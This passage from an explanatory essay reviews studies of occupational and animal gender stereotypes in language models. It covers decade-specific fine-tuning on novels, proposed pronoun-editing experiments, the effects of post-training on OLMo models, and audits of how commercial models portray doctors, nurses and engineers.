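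The closest published test that separates training text by date used novels. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestsellers from 1950 to 2019 and sorted them by decade. They took three existing chatbots (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro) and made seven versions of each, giving each version extra training on the novels of a single decade. They then asked the versions to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". GPT-4 read the completions and recorded the person's gender, agreeing with human judgment in 46 of 50 test cases.

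Each version of Llama completed the sentence about the CEO 50 times:

| Novels used for extra training | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% |

Most of the remaining answers didn't give the CEO a gender. The rise from 8 to 22 percent is from four answers to eleven, which is weak evidence by itself. Grouping the decades makes the change much clearer. The four versions trained on novels from before 1990 made the CEO a man in 117 of 200 answers, and the three later versions did so in 57 of 150. Still, each decade had only one version of Llama, so a quirk in one training run would affect all 50 answers for that decade.

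A larger problem with using the experiment to trace stereotypes to their source is that the model's answers mix the old text with the new. The term "CEO" was missing from the researchers' word counts for the 1950s novels, so the version trained on those novels can't have learned much about CEOs from them. It presumably combined what it had already learned about CEOs from modern text with a general pattern in the novels of important people being men. Madhusudan and colleagues present this mixing as an advantage, since it lets them ask about jobs that the old books rarely mention.

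They also argue that the bias came mainly from the novels, since the three chatbots gave similar answers after the extra training. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 69 to 73 percent of the answers and a man in 1 to 7 percent. But all three chatbots had already been trained on a great deal of modern text in which nurses are women, so they might have given similar answers about nurses without the novels.

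In the study, when old fiction is the last thing a model trains on, its answers about who runs a company shift toward men. So old text can push a modern model toward a stereotype, but the study doesn't show how much of an ordinary chatbot's stereotype came from the small amount of old text in its pre-training.

Researchers can train a separate model from scratch for each historical period on a small scale. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* divided Project Gutenberg's books into five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million tokens of training text for each. The project was about language change, though, and had no modern period to compare with the old ones.

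### An experiment that would separate old text from new

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the old documents in a mixed corpus and measures the effect on a model's job stereotypes. Such an experiment could be modeled on the pronoun swaps.

Editing pronouns would be a better test than deleting the old documents, because deletion would also remove old vocabulary, old subjects and a lot of fiction. Every document would stay in place, and only the pronouns that refer to people in the jobs under study would be edited, so that half are "he" and half are "she". Patients and named people would keep their pronouns. Schaefer and Roberts showed that a language model can sort pronouns this way with few mistakes.

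The researchers would train one model on the original corpus, one on a copy edited only in documents written before, say, 1970, and one on a copy edited only in later documents. They would also need a fourth model, trained on a copy edited only in a random set of later documents that contains as many of the relevant pronouns as the old documents do. Without it, a small effect from editing the old text could mean only that there was little old text to edit.

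The invented rates used earlier (95 percent "he" for doctors in old text and 55 percent in new) give an idea of what to expect if the model weighs all text equally:

| Documents edited | "He" for doctors, corpus 5% old | "He" for doctors, corpus 44% old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 72.6% |
| All old documents | 54.8% | 52.8% |
| All recent documents | 52.3% | 69.8% |
| As many recent documents as there are old ones | 56.8% | 70.4% |

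When old text makes up 5 percent of the corpus, the original model's rate of "he" is seven points above an even split. Editing the old documents removes a little over two of those points, and editing the recent ones removes almost five. Old text would then be responsible for about a third of the lean toward "he". An old document would have, on average, nine times the effect of a recent one, but recent text would still be the larger source overall. When old text makes up 44 percent of the corpus, it is responsible for nearly all of the lean.

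These predictions also show why the experiment would be demanding. If repeated training runs typically differed by two points, researchers would need about eight runs of each version to detect a two-point effect with any confidence. With a corpus like Common Corpus, which is 44 percent old text, two or three runs might be enough. That experiment would be easier, but its results would be less applicable to commercial models, whose training data probably contains far less old text.

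The models could be small. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the first 10,000 steps of the 1B model from scratch just to get more frequent checkpoints, so a university group can do this kind of work. Starting from a late checkpoint would take less compute, but the result would apply mainly to the last text the model was trained on. Old and recent documents would also have to be spread evenly through the training, or the effect of their position could be mistaken for an effect of their age.

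Dating the documents accurately may be harder than the training. The researchers could start with newspapers, journals and library books that have reliable dates, and check a sample by hand for reprints, instead of relying on crawl dates or software that estimates a document's age from its wording.

The finished models should then complete sentences about doctors and nurses written in neutral, old-fashioned and modern wording. If editing the old documents changed the pronoun after "The doctor alighted from" but not after "The doctor logged in to", the model would have learned the old stereotype mainly as a feature of old writing. Most chatbot users would then rarely encounter it.

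## What post-training changes and what it leaves

The pronoun swaps changed what base models learned about jobs. Assistants have also gone through post-training, and many of them write doctors as women more often than as men, the opposite of the old stereotype. The same assistants write almost every nurse as a woman.

### Four versions of one model

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one model through post-training. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a newer relative of the OLMo models in the tracing experiments, because the Allen Institute publishes a copy of it after each stage.

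The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate example answers. The second, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely and the worse one less so. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct result.

The researchers asked each version for the life story of someone in one of 15 jobs, with or without a university education. The prompt didn't state the person's gender but told the model to fill in missing details, such as name, gender and ethnicity. That produced 9,600 stories. A separate language model labeled each main character as male, female or neither. On another 9,600 stories whose prompts did state the gender, its labels were right 90.5 percent of the time and named the wrong gender 5.5 percent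 of the time.

The table shows how the odds of a female character changed. The odds are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a woman, compared with the base model | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

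All three versions wrote about women clearly more often than the base model did. It is less certain that the rate rose with each stage, because the intervals overlap so much that training on example answers alone could account for most of the change.

### More women in every job, in the same order

The job affected the odds that the person was a woman far more than the stage of training did. Those odds were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, 7.40 times as high for a nurse and 1.10 times as high for a doctor. Compared with an artist, they were only 0.23 times as high for an engineer and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

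Odds ratios are hard to picture, so suppose the base model made exactly half of its doctors women. That starting point is invented, but the study's ratios then give the other figures:

| Job | Women in the base model's stories | Women after the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 87% | 95% |
| Doctor | 50% | 76% |
| Engineer | 17% | 40% |
| Carpenter | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The share of women rises in every job, but the order of the jobs stays the same. The odds that a nurse is a woman remain 6.7 times the odds that a doctor is, even though the gap between their shares of women shrinks from 37 percentage points to about 20.

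In the study's job-by-job chart, the jobs dominated by men remain the least likely to go to a woman at every stage. The calculation can't show whether this order survived, because the study's formula multiplies the odds by the same amount for every job and would have hidden a stage that narrowed the gap between nurses and doctors. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training adds women across occupations while the base model's stereotypes persist.

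Post-training had a different effect when the prompt stated the person's gender. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more diverse but hardly increased the diversity of those about women. As a result, the stories about women varied less than those about men, by roughly half a standard deviation. This didn't happen when the model chose the gender itself, so the effect would matter more to someone who asks for a story about a woman engineer than to someone who asks for a story about an engineer.

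### The example answers don't explain the rise

If post-training adds women, the example conversations don't appear to be the reason. OLMo 3's set has about 2.1 million conversations, containing 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones. That 7.7 percent surplus is far too small to more than double the odds of a female character. Where the conversations mention the 15 jobs, most of the workers are men, which should have pushed the model toward male characters.

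These counts don't fully rule out the example answers as a source of the stereotypes. The researchers judged workers' gender from the users' side of each conversation, while the model learns to write the assistant's side. The totals also cover every kind of conversation, of which only a small part may contain invented characters. Schaefer and Roberts changed which pronouns a model used for physicians by editing 0.4 percent of the abstracts it was trained on, so a few thousand short stories about women engineers could matter more than the overall balance of words. To find out, someone would have to count the male and female characters in the example stories alone.

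The older OLMo 7B presents the same puzzle. Thaler and colleagues tested the base model and two post-trained versions. The table compares women's share of each model's output with their share in the Dolma corpus.

| Jobs | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | −8.5 points | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
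| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

Women gained most in science and least in manual work. On average, the final model's output was as far from an even split as Dolma, with both scoring 0.25. In many jobs, the output had gone from too few women to too many.

The example answers for this model also leaned male, with 61 percent male words to 39 percent female. The pairs used in preference training offer a better clue. The preferred answers contained more male words than female ones, but the rejected answers were more lopsided, with an average imbalance of 20.4 percent compared with 12.8 percent for the preferred answers. Preference training works on the difference between the two answers, so it can push a model toward women even when both answers favor men, and nothing in the comparison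 stops that push at an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers had this effect, but they didn't test it by retraining the model on balanced pairs.

Part of the jump from the base model may come from the different prompts. The base model received unfinished sentences such as "The nurse went to", while the post-trained versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a nurse." The two post-trained versions shared the same prompts, so the rise of almost 17 points between them is better evidence that training caused the change.

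### Why the two base models disagree

The base models depart from workforce figures in opposite directions. OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than they appeared in its training text, which already had a smaller share of women than the workforce. In nearly all of 84 jobs, OLMo 3's base model wrote about women more often than workforce figures would predict.

The prompt is again the most likely reason. "The nurse went to" could come from almost any kind of text, including an old novel. The OLMo 3 base model received a paragraph that introduced a personal narrative about "someone" in the job, covering background, aspirations and any challenges they had faced, and listed gender among the details to fill in. That sounds like a recent writing exercise, and a model that has learned how such exercises continue may well produce a woman overcoming obstacles. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15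 jobs partly from early tests of this model, which could have exaggerated the skew, but the result for the 84 jobs suggests that this choice wasn't the main cause.

The training text may also have changed between the two generations of model. If earlier chatbots wrote many of the stories about women scientists now on the web, a new base model could learn the pattern before any post-training. Nobody appears to have given both base models the same prompts. This test would separate the effect of the prompt wording from that of the training text, and it would be easy to run because anyone can download both models.

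### Doctors and nurses in commercial models

The best-known figures for doctors and nurses are now out of date. They come from *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024), a study of 6,000 stories of about 100 words, collected between December 2023 and January 2024. The researchers wrote 100 prompts and submitted each one five times per profession to four models.

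| Model | Women among doctors | Women among surgeons | Women among nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 79% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 98% |
| US Census data, 2022 | 39% | 18% | 88% |

In all three professions, every model wrote about women more often than the census figures would predict. But in every model, nurses were still the most often women, and surgeons were less often women than doctors in general. The stereotype therefore remained, although a reader who saw only the figures for doctors might think it had reversed.

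The researchers then requested another 43,200 stories, adding a word such as "humble" or "senior" before the profession. For "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" doctors and surgeons, the share of women fell below 12 percent in all four models. Senior doctors were less often women than junior doctors in three of the models, and the same was true of surgeons in two. The share of women among nurses hardly changed, staying at 92 percent or more whatever their temperament or rank.

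Results depend heavily on the wording. Menz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 wrote 58 percent of nurses and 43 percent of doctors as women. In their own tests, the figures for a model of the same name were 100 and 50 percent. The versions may have differed, but a single percentage doesn't describe a model's behavior in general.

A more recent audit found that four models hardly varied workers' gender within a job. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models for more than a million short profiles of American workers in 41 jobs. For the typical job, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every profile the same gender. GPT-4 gave 99 percent of profiles the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89 percent.

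Three of the four models made most of their doctors women, although women were 46 percent of the official category that the study used. The models' nurses were also women more often than nurses in the workforce, but by a smaller margin because women's share of the workforce was already high. The difference was most striking for chefs, since women are 23 percent of American chefs but were between 59 and 100 percent of the models' chefs.

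Such reversals were the exception, occurring in 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model. In 20 of those 27, a mostly male job became mostly female. Elsewhere the models mostly exaggerated the existing majority, making truck drivers, electricians and construction workers even more male. The study's overall figures for women are less clear. In its combined calculation, women are 6.1 points below their real share in a typical job, but in separate calculations for three of the four models, they are 7 to 11 points above it.

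A model that nearly always chooses one gender can switch from all-male doctors to all-female doctors without ever producing a realistic mix. The teacher who once got thirty hospital stories about men might now get thirty about women and none about men. The audit used one fixed prompt, and the companies have since withdrawn some of the models, so the exact shares may not apply to other prompts or newer models.

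### Gone from the answer, or gone from the model

A model that writes a story about a woman doctor may still link medicine with men. The link could remain in the model's internal numbers or reappear in its answers to a different kind of question. The arrogant surgeons in the JAMA study suggest that it reappears. There is also some evidence that it remains internally, since An and colleagues found that a job shifted the internal gender of a name, mostly in models that had already gone through post-training.

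Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for something closer to a judgment about ability. They gave three small models, two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, sentences from people who sounded like experts or beginners. One expert sentence was "I've studied this topic in depth for years." They averaged the models' internal numbers for each group and subtracted:

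expertise direction = average for experts − average for beginners.

A new prompt's expertise score is its position along this direction. To test whether the direction affected the models' behavior, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from a model's internal numbers while the model judged resumes for an information technology job. The smaller Gemma model recommended hiring 49.6 percent of candidates without the change, 74.6 percent with the direction added and 24.8 percent with it subtracted. This experiment is stronger evidence than An and colleagues' correlations.

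Fuentes and Mueller added a line such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer" to work questions from 20 professions. They conclude that models can hold biased representations of competence that don't show in their answers. They also found that post-training generally raised expertise scores but left the order of the demographic groups largely unchanged.

The results for gender are weaker than that conclusion suggests. The average difference between men and women was not statistically significant and may be noise, so the unchanged order means little. Gaps did appear in particular occupations, but their size and direction varied with the job and the model. In the larger Gemma model, some of the combined results ran against the old stereotype, with Black and Hispanic women scoring higher than other groups and White men scoring considerably lower.

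The hiring test found no significant gender difference in the scores or the decisions either. The larger Gemma model accepted 80.2 percent of resumes with White men's names and 76.6 percent of the same resumes with White women's names, a difference of four resumes out of 111. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the direction predicted that model's decisions poorly. The study shows that a model can have an internal difference that doesn't appear in its answers, but it doesn't show that post-trained models have a hidden bias toward rating women as less competent.

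In psychological tests of implicit bias, people usually respond more slowly to pairings that go against a stereotype. Lee (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted these tests to models that write out their reasoning, measuring how many tokens they used to process each pairing. On the race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse of the human pattern, using more tokens for pairings that fit the stereotype. Lee connects this with safety mechanisms that make the model deliberate longer on sensitive subjects.

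If that explanation is right, the association is still there in some form, because a model has to recognize a stereotyped pairing before it can take extra care over it. But longer reasoning could also reflect a general caution about any question on gender, and we can't distinguish the two explanations by counting tokens.

Step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' results on implicit-bias tests with and without it. Reasoning cut the measured bias by up to 91 percent, but the effect depended on the model and the kind of bias. A model that can answer with or without reasoning might therefore pass a test in one mode and fail it in the other.

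### Animals are still "he"

A clearer male default remains in stories that don't mention a job. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" or names another place, and asked them to continue it. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and its gender wasn't stated. Software identified which pronouns referred to the animal, and its results closely matched the researchers' labels on a sample of 200 stories.

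Of 23,800 animals, 40.6 percent were male and 2.2 percent were female. The rest were "it" or "they", or had no pronoun at all. The researchers compared the results with a survey in which 1,327 people had continued nearly the same story:

| Writer | Male | Female | Women's share when the animal had a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Survey participants | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

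The models used "he" about as often as people did. The main difference was that the models used neutral wording where some people would have written "she". The participants were readers of a data journalism site who chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and they saw only the river version. But the gap between 5 and 25 percent is too large for these limitations to matter much. More than half of the models' few female animals were cats.

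OLMo 3's tendency to favor women in stories about workers doesn't carry over to its animal characters. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote about women more often than workforce figures would predict in most of the jobs that Gadhia and colleagues tested. But the news release *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports that 12 percent of OLMo 3's animals were male and 85 percent were neutral, which leaves about 3 percent female.

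Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers added safeguards for stories about people in jobs, which have drawn a lot of criticism, but overlooked stories about animals. Walsh told UW News that companies may be using neutral wording to avoid gender bias when the context is ambiguous. Both ideas fit the results, but the study tested no base models, so it can't show what post-training changed. The prompts also differed, since only the one for a worker's life story included a request for a gender.

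Calling an unknown bear "he" also resembles the older habit of calling an unknown physician "he". Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that women became more common among the human characters in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not. A model could have learned to make bears male from children's books, old or new, and no one had a reason to correct it.

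### Overcorrection or counterweight

Some researchers interpret the large number of women doctors as an overcorrection. In Galvin's Euronews article *AI models like ChatGPT think all nurses are women*, Sarah Saxena, an anesthesiologist who studies AI images of doctors and had no part in the JAMA study, said that gender shares "might be overcorrected". Van der Linden and colleagues likewise say that safety measures in some models appear to overcorrect. Their strongest example is Gemini 2.5, which portrayed 78 percent of engineers as women when the true figure was 15 percent.

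The numbers support "overcorrection" more strongly as a description of the result than as an explanation of its cause. These studies include no developer's instructions or targets, and the open OLMo data contain no obvious push toward women in jobs. OLMo 3 already favored women before post-training, at least with that prompt.

The other interpretation is that the extra women in these stories fairly offset everything else people read. Van der Linden and colleagues allow that women's high share of prestigious jobs could be seen as aspirational. They cite research showing that people are less likely to think a career is attainable when they don't see people like themselves in it, and that role models who defy a stereotype can increase motivation and confidence. A girl whose schoolbooks mention men twice as often as women might benefit from a chatbot that favors women engineers. The argument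 is reasonable, but none of these studies measured whether the stories changed anyone's ambitions.

A counterweight to the old stereotype would explain the results for engineers and surgeons, but not for nurses. It would include more men in nursing than the workforce does, and the models include fewer. If thirty stories about nurses matched the American workforce, about four of the nurses would be men, but the models in the JAMA study would usually have produced none. "Overcorrection" doesn't describe this result either, since the models moved further toward the stereotype.

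A general push toward women explains both jobs better. Start with the census shares that Menz and colleagues used and multiply the odds of a woman by five in each profession:

| Profession | Women in the census data | After multiplying the odds by five | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 18% | 52% | 36–80% |
| Doctor | 39% | 76% | 50–84% |
| Nurse | 88% | 97% | 98–100% |

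The multiplier is invented, and the models didn't start from census figures, but a single multiplier of about that size comes close to reproducing all three results. It makes most doctors and nearly all nurses women, yet the odds of a woman remain more than eleven times as high for a nurse as for a doctor. Anyone who looked only at doctors would wrongly conclude that the stereotype had gone.

Which error matters more depends on the use. A company that generates profiles of hospital staff to plan a product needs them to roughly match the real workforce, including the men who work as nurses. A teacher may prefer an even split, or a higher share of women among surgeons than in the real workforce. A model that makes nearly all doctors and nurses women suits neither of them. Gadhia and colleagues use the workforce figures as a reference point but say that models need not match them. Van der Linden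 and colleagues call for evaluations that make such choices explicit and adjustable.
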